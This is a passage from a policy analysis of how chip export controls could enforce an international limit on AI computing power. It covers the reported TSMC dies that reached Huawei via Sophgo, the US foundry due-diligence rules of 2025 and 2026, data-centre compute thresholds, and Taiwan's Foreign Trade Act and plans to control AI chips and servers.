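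These counts are not all independent. Moolenaar takes the number from SemiAnalysis, and one of Warren's references is the Reuters report that quotes Heim. Allen's figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict Heim's. Any real gap may come from what each person counted, though this is only a guess. Heim starts with everything TSMC made to the design and infers where it went, whereas a lower figure might cover a shorter period or leave out dies that never reached Huawei. Tyson's headline loosely refers to two million AI processors, but the text refers to two million "compute chiplets", meaning dies, and one processor can contain more than one die.

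Heim's figure is consistent with the reported value of the wafers. At an assumed price of about $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Getting three million dies from them would require 60 usable dies per wafer, which is reasonable for a very large die.

The number of accelerators Huawei could make from these dies depends on the model. Moolenaar says both the 910B and the later 910C contain the TSMC die, and analysts generally describe the 910C as two compute dies in one package. At two dies each, nearly three million dies would be enough for just under 1.5 million accelerators, and two million would be enough for one million. The total would be higher if Huawei used many of the dies one per accelerator. Packaging losses or a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would reduce it.

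Even the lower figures are huge by the standards of the proposed agreements. If each accelerator had only a third of the power of an Nvidia H100, a million and a half of them would equal 500,000 H100s, about 31,000 times the capacity that the MIRI draft treaty would let an owner keep undeclared.

### What TSMC checked

TSMC described its export checks in its annual reports before the case came to light. The main one was a policy called "No ECCN, No Shipment". An ECCN, or export control classification number, shows where an item falls on the American control list, and therefore whether it needs a licence for a given destination. According to TSMC's report for 2022, customers had to provide this number and the product's end use, which TSMC used to apply for any export licences it needed. Taiwan's trade regulator had certified the programme. TSMC also gave its staff 12 face-to-face training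 sessions and an online course in 2022.

The customer thus supplied the two most important pieces of information, the chip's classification and its end use. A designer that understated its chip's performance would give TSMC the wrong classification code, and TSMC would have no reason to seek a licence.

The 2022 report does not mention screening customers' names or reviewing their designs. TSMC very probably screened names, since supplying a listed company without a licence is illegal, but a search for Sophgo would have found nothing before January 2025. Checking that the customer was a real business would probably not have helped either. Heise describes Sophgo as a company specialising in AI chips for particular applications, although Warren calls the intermediary a shell entity and Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company.

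TSMC's engineers had the design file, but it is unclear whether anyone compared it with the customer's declaration. Overall, the checks established who was ordering and what that company said about its product, but not who had really designed the chip, how powerful the finished processor would be or who would end up with it.

TSMC has hundreds of customers, which makes this kind of checking harder. The ten largest brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024. Sophgo was presumably among the smaller customers, which get less individual attention but can still order millions of dies.

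### Whether the design was a warning

TSMC defended itself in its annual report for 2024 by arguing that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility into the downstream use or user" of the chips it makes. Its 2025 report repeats the argument and adds that export controls often depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry may be unable to verify independently. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which could be true of direct sales even if Sophgo passed every die on to Huawei.

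In Heim's view, TSMC should not have made the chip at all, because it was designed for AI applications and the customer, Sophgo, had its headquarters in China. The risk that Huawei might get the chip was an additional reason to refuse. If this is right, TSMC's limited knowledge of the final user is largely irrelevant, because the American rules on advanced chips applied to Sophgo as a Chinese company.

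The central question is then whether TSMC could tell that the chip was powerful enough to need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry cannot determine who originally developed a design or what it is for, but argues that this die should probably have made TSMC suspicious anyway. The die had tens of billions of transistors, making it difficult and expensive to develop, and it came from a little-known company with ties to a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware.

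TSMC could reply that a foundry following BIS's October 2023 guidance literally might not have caught the order. The dies' "tens of billions" of transistors could be below the guidance's threshold of 50 billion, and Moolenaar's letter suggests that the dies left TSMC unpackaged, before anyone had added the high-bandwidth memory that was the other warning sign.

This point about the guidance is fair, but it does not fully answer the critics, because a foundry can ask for more evidence, apply for a licence or turn down the work without proving that a chip is for Huawei. TSMC did something similar after the Sophgo case, when it investigated PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, and ended the relationship. TSMC had also made Huawei's own chips until 2020, so it may have had older Huawei designs to compare with Sophgo's, although its duty to keep customers' designs confidential might have restricted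 this.

On balance, TSMC's defence is only partly convincing. It probably could not have known that the dies were going to Huawei, but it could have seen that Sophgo, an obscure Chinese company, was ordering a great many very large AI dies. American policy has since moved towards the critics' view. Under a November 2026 rule, foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge a chip's performance (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

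### Who caught it, and how late

An outside laboratory detected the breach by examining a finished product. As far as is known, neither TSMC's checks nor any government's inspections had found it earlier. The orders had begun sometime in 2023, between ten months and almost two years before the discovery, and TSMC had probably made most of the dies by then.

Earlier detection would have greatly reduced the number of dies Huawei received. Three million dies over 21 months is about 140,000 a month. If production was steady and someone had noticed after the first 90 days, Huawei would have received roughly 430,000. The MIRI draft would have governments update their chip registers every 90 days. But a register would have helped only if someone had checked its entries against the chips themselves, because Sophgo's dies could have been listed as a lawful order from a legitimate customer.

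The laboratory could find the die only because it got hold of a 910B. If a government put its accelerators straight into a guarded data centre, outsiders might never obtain one, so an agreement would need inspectors with a right to take samples. Once TechInsights had identified the manufacturer, linking the die to a customer did not take long. A teardown can show which foundry made a die but not who ordered it, and TSMC's order records are the natural place to look for that.

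Enforcement also came mainly from outside Taiwan. A Canadian company found the die, and the US government investigated and stopped the shipments under American law. TSMC also notified Taiwan's government, which added Huawei to its own list of restricted buyers only after the scandal. If the United States did not support a compute limit, Taiwan would have to do much of this work itself.

Sophgo's alleged deception was about who would receive the chips. A production quota would be less vulnerable to this because every AI die would count towards the total, whoever bought it. A designer could still evade a quota by misdescribing an AI die as something else or understating its performance.

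## The US rule on foundries' checks of their customers

Since January 2025, the US Foundry Due Diligence rule has set out how foundries must check the companies that order chips from them. It applies to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea because their advanced chips fall under the FDPR. BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. It is the most detailed system of customer checks that foundries now use, and an agreement on computing power could borrow from it.

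### Why BIS stopped relying on customers' figures

By January 2025, BIS (2025) had concluded that its earlier warning sign for foundries, more than 50 billion transistors plus high-bandwidth memory, was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. The foundry had little way to check the customer's performance figures, and its contract might forbid it to analyse the design file.

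BIS therefore built the new rule around two facts that are easier to establish. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and the foundry and the packaging company can work out between them roughly how many transistors are in the finished package. The formula for each die is:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, regardless of how many the customer's design uses. A foundry can therefore calculate the transistor count from the die's dimensions without opening the design file. If a package contains several dies, their counts are added.

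### A presumption and three ways out of it

The rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, as well as chips with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the wafer instead of lying flat. This includes every leading AI chip, but also most recent phone and PC processors.

A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class and is meant for data centres. The company then needs a licence wherever that class requires one. The presumption about data centres matters because some chips for other uses need no licence, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes. The presumption does not bind companies further down the supply chain, such as server makers.

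The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The chip's designer is on an American list of approved designers, or has a temporary status called "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other places under an American arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, this limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
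3. A packaging company on a second American list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Before the rule, a foundry could generally ship a chip unless something suggested that it was too powerful. Now the foundry needs a positive reason to treat an advanced chip as harmless before shipping it.

### Approved and authorised firms

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most were American, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Meta. MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi from Japan, and NXP from the Netherlands were also on the list, but no South Korean company was. The list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including ASE and Amkor as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also make chips.

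A committee of US government agencies decides which companies join either list. It considers an applicant's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, its business relationships and its home country's export controls, and it may ask for a site visit first. It cannot admit a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The committee can later suspend or remove companies it has admitted.

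Authorised status is a stopgap for designers that the committee has not vetted. To qualify, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, which include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. It must not be located in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent, and it must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

This status was due to become harder to get after 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. After that date, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

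### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

The foundry completes a questionnaire for each authorised designer. The questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party to the deal is on an American screening list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. If the foundry cannot explain a worrying answer, it must investigate before going ahead.

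The foundry also sends BIS a quarterly report. The report includes the completed form, the designer's name, address and contact, and the product names, quantities and, where known, model numbers of the relevant chips sold. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered sales from 31 January to 30 April. Later reports are also due about a month after the quarter ends, so BIS may not learn of a sale made on 1 February until the end of May. BIS gave the reporting duty to foundries because only a few can make such chips, while many more companies design or package them.

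Foundries do not have to include sales to approved designers in their quarterly reports, so the reports leave out most of the world's AI chips, including Nvidia's.

### One order under the January 2025 rule

Suppose a small company in Singapore, with no Chinese owners, designs an AI chip. It wants TSMC to make the dies with a 7-nanometre process and ASE to package them in Taiwan, and it wants the finished chips sent to Singapore. Each die measures 300 square millimetres, and the process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre.

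TSMC would first check the manufacturing process. Seven nanometres is more advanced than 16/14, so the presumption applies. TSMC would then check the designer, which is not on the approved list and cannot be authorised because Singapore is in neither qualifying group. The remaining test is the transistor count, which is 90 million × 300 = 27 billion for one die. If ASE attests that each package will contain a single die, the total is below 30 billion and TSMC can treat the chip as uncontrolled.

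If the company wants two dies in each package, the total is 54 billion transistors and the presumption still applies. TSMC would then need an American licence unless the designer got onto the approved list.

A similar company based in Taiwan could qualify as authorised. TSMC could then make the two-die version without relying on the transistor count, but would have to vet the company and report the quantities to BIS. Nvidia could order a million much larger dies with no transistor limit or quarterly report.

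The transistor limit also applies per package, not to the whole order, so the Singaporean company could buy 100,000 single-die chips and connect them. The January version still let Chinese designers use the two packaging routes. Sophgo, for example, would have needed a trustworthy attestation but not necessarily a licence.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, sent BIS detailed objections in March 2025. Several were about chips that the rule has little reason to cover. The association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, or at least those without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent. It also asked for an exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, since the foundry may have to send them to an outside packaging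 company and get them back. Both requests seem reasonable for a rule about AI chips.

Another request concerned multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design typically yields only a few hundred dies per batch, which the association considers too few to support AI applications. If BIS still wanted some control, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per run per customer. This exemption would hardly matter to an export control aimed at large Chinese data centres, but it could matter under a strict compute limit. If each die had almost 30 billion transistors, 600 dies would have about as many as 225 H100s, while the MIRI draft limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s.

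The strongest objection was about timing. Under the third route, a foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafers, when the packaging company has no finished chip to examine and can only describe the planned package. The association wanted BIS to drop the attestation when the foundry ships to an approved packaging company. That would remove the early attestation but leave the foundry with even less evidence. A second attestation after packaging would work better, especially for a production quota, which would need a count of what the packaging company made.

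The association also wanted BIS to ignore "dummy" transistors, which do no calculating and only help the manufacturing steps work evenly across the die. This is fair in principle, but someone would have to examine the design to count them, and BIS's formula is useful because it needs only the die's area and the process.

Finally, the association asked BIS to extend an approved company's status to its subsidiaries. It argued that the parent is responsible for its subsidiaries' checks anyway, and that the subsidiaries would otherwise lose business to foreign packaging companies.

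### Subsidiaries outside China

BIS designed the January 2025 rule to work alongside the AI Diffusion Framework and its worldwide licence requirement. After the Commerce Department declined to enforce the framework that May, it was unclear what a foundry had to do about a presumed AI chip bound for a country such as Malaysia. A member of the House of Representatives has called on the government to enforce the rule on foundries' checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

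In early June 2026 BIS stated that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries needed a licence. The statement dealt with finished products such as Nvidia's, but Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that a front company could still have a foundry make chips to its own design (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). On 8 June the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Andy Kim wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asking it to address such orders directly. They argued that the gap would substantially undermine every other American restriction on China's access to advanced computing.

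### The rule since 19 November 2026

BIS closed much of the gap five months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to its press release, BIS issued the new rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also wrote it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed the text for publication.

The new rule removes both packaging routes for many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains who is affected. A designer loses these routes if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country for which the United States already restricts AI chips, such as China or Russia. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The stated worry is that Chinese investors set up disguised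 companies in South-East Asia and divide a powerful chip into parts that each stay below the transistor limit.

These designers can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status. A designer with a Chinese parent cannot get either status, so the foundry needs a licence for its advanced chips. The Singaporean company in the example has no Chinese owners and could apply for approval. Until it was approved, TSMC would need a licence even for the 27-billion-transistor version, which it could previously have shipped without one by relying on ASE's statement.

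The change also formally ended the AI Diffusion Framework and its worldwide licence requirement. BIS now requires licences for the countries it restricted before the framework and for the five new ones, although American-owned companies in those five are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope that the FDPR for advanced chips had gained since 2024. American regulations therefore already apply to an advanced chip that TSMC sends to a customer in Germany or Japan, even though the sale normally needs no licence. Washington could hold such customers to a compute limit by changing the licence requirement, without first extending its jurisdiction.

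### What TSMC and Samsung did

TSMC acted almost at once. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by 20 November it had called a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC will generally limit affected Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Those conditions seem stricter than the presumption, which does not cover ordinary chips at these older processes.

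Until then, TSMC could check the computing power and other technical features of certain Chinese designs and decide that they did not need a licence. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November.

TSMC's new guidance also requires staff to look more closely at where a customer operates, who its parent company and major shareholders are, which companies will package its chips, and how the chips will be shipped. The checks extend to orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. This is sensible because a front company in Taiwan that hid its Chinese owners could still pass as an authorised designer.

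Tracing owners matters more because another American rule, which would extend controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, is not in force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

Samsung told Chinese customers that it would stop some shipments until it had American licences, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). The newspaper named Baidu's AI chip business, Kunlun, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, as Chinese customers of Samsung. The number of shipments that have stopped is not known.

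The rule also affects phone processors, because foundries can no longer use the packaging routes to show that these customers' chips are harmless. An industry source expected Washington to license consumer phone chips but warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it reviewed whether they complied.

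The episode shows that foundries can halt a whole class of orders within days. But Washington already distrusted the customers affected, and they matter much less to TSMC than Nvidia does.

### A limit on quantity for data centres

The November rule also limits how much computing power some customers can rent. Chinese companies can use advanced chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around that position by controlling the chips that go into the data centre.

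An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies with Chinese headquarters or parents with access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster describes how far the limit extends:

- It covers a single data centre or several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole.
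- A data centre that starts serving such customers above the threshold later on also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, are exempt.

The MIRI draft lists an H100 at 15,840 TPP, so under the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP a data centre could provide these customers with up to 757 H100s without a licence (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 757.6). The number would be lower for newer, more powerful chips, which is an advantage of writing the limit in TPP.

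The threshold is about 47 times the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for a new training run in about 39 days.

This is a working example of a per-cluster limit, although it requires a licence application rather than imposing an outright ban. BIS decides case by case whether a data centre may exceed the limit. The control already appears to affect business decisions. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

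The obvious way around the limit is to spread the work across several data centres. Ten unlinked data centres with 757 H100s each would provide 7,570 chips without any centre exceeding the limit. Splitting the chips up makes it harder to train one large model, but matters less for running finished models or training many small ones. BIS expects foundries, chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' owners, but only the data centre knows how many chips each customer has rented. An agreement with this kind of limit would therefore need someone to check the data centres' figures.

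### What an agreement could reuse

The presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule for a production quota. Under a similar presumption, every large, advanced logic die would count towards the quota unless the foundry or a trusted packaging company showed that it should not, so a designer would gain little by misdescribing an AI die. TSMC and Samsung already have staff who apply this test, and inspectors could apply the formula without seeing confidential designs. The per-package limit would need to change, or at least be combined with a limit on the total number of packages, to stop designers from connecting many small chips.

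Designers on the approved list are currently exempt from the presumption and can order as many advanced dies as TSMC can make. An agreement could instead give each of them an annual allowance in TPP, which the foundry would check before accepting an order. This would be a much bigger step than vetting, because foundries would have to refuse orders from companies that had done nothing wrong.

The allowance would also need a reliable figure for each chip's TPP. Transistor counts identify likely AI chips, but they do not measure performance. BIS's January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China requires a laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, to test the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. Inspectors under an agreement could do the same.

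The quarterly reports already give the designer, the product and the quantity, which is most of what a register of production would need. They would also have to cover approved designers, or they would miss most AI chips. This should not be difficult, since TSMC knows how many dies it sells to Nvidia. Reports on high-bandwidth memory would provide a second count to compare with the first, but the rule requires reports only on logic chips.

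A harder problem is that the United States controls the system. The foundries send their reports to BIS, not to Taipei, Seoul or an international body, and American officials alone decide who is on the lists. In less than two years, Washington has stopped enforcing the licence requirement that the rule relied on, postponed the deadline for authorised designers, and then closed two routes with three days' notice. If the United States left an agreement or repealed the rule, American law would no longer require TSMC and Samsung to make these checks. Taiwan and South Korea would need their own legal power to require the same checks and receive the results.

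## Taiwan's export law and its extension to AI chips and servers

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs controls exports of advanced technology under the Foreign Trade Act, which gives it broad powers, including some expressly for carrying out international agreements. As of 7 December 2026, however, the ministry had not used these powers to control AI chips as a class. It restricted sales to named companies such as Huawei and otherwise relied largely on American rules to keep AI chips out of China. It now plans to add AI chips and servers to its own control list, which would create a Taiwanese licence system that could later help enforce a limit on AI computing power.

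### What needs a permit

Taiwan does not restrict exports unless the government has a reason to. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), those reasons include treaties, trade agreements, defence, public security and "policy". Article 13 sets stricter rules for what it calls strategic high-tech goods. One of its four listed purposes is "to implement international cooperation and agreements". That wording would suit a compute limit, because "cooperation" seems broad enough to include an arrangement that Taiwan helps to enforce but cannot formally join.

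Under Article 13, nobody may export a listed good without authorisation, and the exporter must truthfully declare the end user and the intended use. The ministry chooses the goods and the regulated destinations by public notice, without a vote in the legislature. In November 2025, it proposed 18 additions covering advanced chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and 3D printers, and opened a 60-day preview period (Taipei Times, 2025). According to BIS's *TAIWAN EXPORT CONTROL INFORMATION*, Taiwan bases its list on those of the export control groups it cannot join, and it has had a catch-all control since 2004.

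Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an exporter applies for a permit by submitting the sales documents and a statement of end use from the foreign buyer or its government. A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. A company with a certified compliance programme, as TSMC has had, can get a three-year permit for many countries and buyers if it sends the ministry a yearly internal review. Exporters must keep their records for five years, and officials can demand documents showing where the goods eventually went.

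Article 24 of the Act is broader, letting the trade administration ask any exporter for information about its business, whether or not it exports listed goods, and inspect the company if necessary. An exporter that refuses risks a fine or a suspension of its exports for up to a year. TSMC is an exporter, so the ministry could probably use this article to ask how many AI dies TSMC makes and for whom. But the power belongs to Taiwan's officials, and neither the Act nor the regulations provide for foreign inspectors. Anyone who learns a company's trade information through their duties must also keep it confidential except for official use. An agreement would have to settle whether sending production figures to an international body counts as official use.

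### Why selling AI chips to China was not a crime

The penalties for exporting listed goods without a permit depend on the destination. Sending them to a "restricted region" is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500), or both. For any other destination, the penalties are only administrative: a fine of up to the same amount, a suspension of exports for one month to a year, or the loss of the company's registration as an exporter.

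Taiwan treats China as a restricted region only for 12 types of chipmaking equipment. The restriction does not cover chips or the main materials for wafers, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Public Television Service on a legislative hearing. The law is therefore stricter about exporting wafer-polishing machines to China than about exporting servers with Nvidia processors.

As a result, an unauthorised sale of AI chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan, even though it usually broke American rules. Officials could warn a seller about those rules, but prosecutors had to find another offence to charge, which could be harder to prove, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report.

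### The entity list

The main exception was the entity list. In June 2025 the ministry added 601 names, including Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC, and Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export controlled items to any of them (official statement in MLex, *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list*, 2025). Washington had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, but Taipei officially agreed only with this listing, about eight months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's processor. TechNews's *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026) reports that the ministry published an updated list on 9 June 2026, the same evening that it responded to Bloomberg's report of wider controls.

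A list of names is easy to apply but easy to get around. It would not have stopped TSMC's sales to Sophgo unless Taipei had already known about Sophgo, and a smuggler can form a new company faster than officials can list it. It would also do little to enforce a compute limit, because Microsoft, Google and the other large buyers of AI chips are not suspects. A government that wanted to limit their purchases would need a control on the product.

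### Servers sent through Japan and Indonesia

On 20 May 2026, the coast guard in the northern port of Keelung caught a group allegedly smuggling Super Micro AI servers to China. Bloomberg described the arrests that month as Taiwan's first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers. The charge was falsifying documents. The official press release did not mention that the servers had allegedly gone through Japan, or that the authorities suspected an earlier batch had reached Hong Kong.

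*Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group falsified documents to export 74 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, which reached China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs intercepted another 56 servers in Taiwan. The Public Television Service, apparently describing the same case, reports that eight people were charged.

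On these figures, 74 of the 130 servers (57%) got out. A B300 server usually holds eight processors, so these would contain about 592. Even counting each B300 as one H100, which greatly understates its power, that is 37 times what the MIRI draft treaty would let an owner keep undeclared. Export controls meant mainly to slow a country's chip supply can still work despite leaks of this size, but a strict limit on clusters could not.

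The case is also encouraging for enforcement, because prosecutors went from the seizure to an indictment in about three months and charged employees of two important American companies. The United States, by contrast, had announced no penalty against TSMC two years after the discovery of the Sophgo dies.

But the charges reported so far depend on the false documents. If the group had openly declared a sale to an unlisted company in China, Taiwanese prosecutors might have had no case. Putting AI servers on the control list, and making China a restricted region for them, would fix this. It would do little to detect a shipment that leaves for Japan with plausible papers, since officials would still have to find out where the servers went next. The legislature's legal bureau argued in July that controls should apply earlier in the transaction, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口*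 (2026).

The ministry said on 6 December that several more cases had entered judicial investigation, but gave no details. Two days earlier, Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. The ministry has held 18 sessions this year to remind companies of Taiwanese and foreign export rules and of the need to check their buyers.

### The plan to control AI chips and servers

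Taiwan and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026. Washington cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% in exchange for investment in the American technology industry and other concessions. Taiwan also made commitments on export controls. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported in November that the ministry plans to use the agreement to align Taiwan's regulations with the FDPR, the rule that extends American controls to foreign-made chips.

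It isn't yet clear what alignment would involve. Ordinary export law covers chips that leave Taiwanese ports, so Taiwan does not need the FDPR's extraterritorial reach to control them. Adopting the American definitions of which chips and destinations need a licence would be more useful. One of Bloomberg's sources expected Taipei to restrict chips above a threshold of processing power, much as Washington does, and to apply the restriction to every customer in China. Taiwanese law would then include a measure of an AI chip's processing power, which a compute limit would also need.

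The plan has advanced slowly. In June the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that the ministry had begun amending the rules but needed agreement from the national security, science and finance authorities (TechNews (2026), in *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴*). In October Kung confirmed to Bloomberg that AI servers and advanced chips would go on the control list, and that sending them to China without permission would then be a crime. He gave no start date (Liberty Times (2026), in *台灣出手了！*). The maximum of five years in prison reported in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* is the existing penalty for unauthorised shipments to restricted regions, which the plan would extend to AI hardware.

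None of this was in force by 7 December. In its latest statement, the ministry said the wider controls were under review, and it did not answer questions about them from the news agency AFP (Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*).

In early June, scholars were still warning that Washington might raise tariffs if Taiwan's legislature rejected the trade agreement (廖, 2026, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅*), so the legislature had not approved it by then. It is unclear whether it has done so since. Opposition parties hold a majority in the legislature, which makes approval less certain.

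Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act already lets the ministry list AI chips by notice, so it may not need to wait for the legislature to vote. The Act requires a vote on any part of a trade agreement that changes a statute. Some legislators have proposed amending the Act itself by adding an Article 13-2, which the legislature discussed at its hearing on 2 November. The new article would write certain chips, wafer materials, components and machines into the law. It would also increase the penalties, make confiscation of illegal profits mandatory and add a clause against routing goods through third countries.

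Experts at the hearing disagreed about whether this was necessary. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research wanted a law that could respond faster to changes in the chip supply chain. Lin Ching-fu of National Tsing Hua University thought the ministry could achieve the same aims by notice, with a separate list of high-tech goods for China. Lin's approach looks better for the list, because AI chips change every year and a statute can't easily keep up. But only the legislature can increase the maximum penalty, and a fine of $92,500 is roughly the 2025 price of three H100s.

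### How closely to follow Washington

The best argument for alignment is that Taiwan depends on another country's law to protect its own interests. With its own controls, Taiwan could prosecute smugglers directly, and the controls would remain if the United States changed or dropped its rules, as it did several times in 2025 and 2026. They would also help Taiwan keep the lower tariff. The scholars' concerns in June included the lack of an upper limit on US tariffs under Section 301.

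Kung said that some of Taiwan's measures "will correspond to American ones", which raises some doubt about how independent the controls would be. If Taiwan updated its list whenever the United States did, it would probably follow if Washington relaxed its controls. A compute limit would require Taiwan to keep its controls even when the United States wanted more chips.

A researcher in Taiwan, cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), has proposed that Taipei close gaps in its entity list by reviewing companies that Washington listed before 2022, rather than automatically adopting every American designation. This seems sensible, because some American listings reflect disputes that do not involve Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials can better defend a decision, in court or to Beijing, if they have examined the evidence themselves. But reviews take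 time, and front companies benefit from the delay.

Beijing objects to the whole policy. When Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's governing party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". China could also retaliate under rules it introduced in April 2026, which let it act against those who help cut off its access to important products. Wu Chia-hsun, also of the Chung-Hua Institution, warns that Taiwanese engineers living in cities such as Shanghai could face prosecution or be unable to leave. His warning appears in *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制*, an article from the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia (2026) that draws on Taipei Times reports.

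Companies worry about having to obey two contradictory sets of rules. Chips and electronic components make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, so China has plenty of trade to threaten. SunMedia also reports that the server maker Gigabyte has paused some orders for South-East Asia while it waits for export licences. The region accounts for 20–25% of Gigabyte's server business. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are assessing the effect on their deliveries.

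However, these delays come from the American rule of November 2026, and Taiwan's companies would face them whatever Taipei did. A matching Taiwanese rule would add paperwork and criminal liability, but it would ban few sales that are legal today. The risk of retaliation is the more serious objection, since Taipei could no longer tell Beijing that it was only tolerating American law.

### Exports to friendly countries

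If AI chips go on the list, Article 13 will in principle require authorisation to export them anywhere, including to the United States, but the current regulations are lenient towards buyers in friendly countries. Permits can last up to two years for exports to countries in all four multilateral export control groups. The official English text is unclear on sales to the United States and Japan, but it appears to waive the permit for small orders and for exporters with a certified compliance programme, provided that the buyer is not on the entity list. TSMC's shipments to American customers would probably qualify for this waiver.

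The ministry wrote these regulations and could amend them without new legislation. It could then refuse a permit for an American order above an agreed limit, citing the implementation of international agreements as its purpose. A company that shipped anyway would face the administrative penalties but not prison. The small fine would hardly deter TSMC, but a suspension of exports would hurt it severely. The Act does let a suspended exporter complete existing deals that the trade administration has verified.

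The Foreign Trade Act contains two other powers that fit a compute limit surprisingly well:

- Article 6 lets the ministry suspend exports to a particular country when a treaty, an agreement or "international cooperation" requires it. The government must submit the measure to the legislature for ratification within a month of publishing it.
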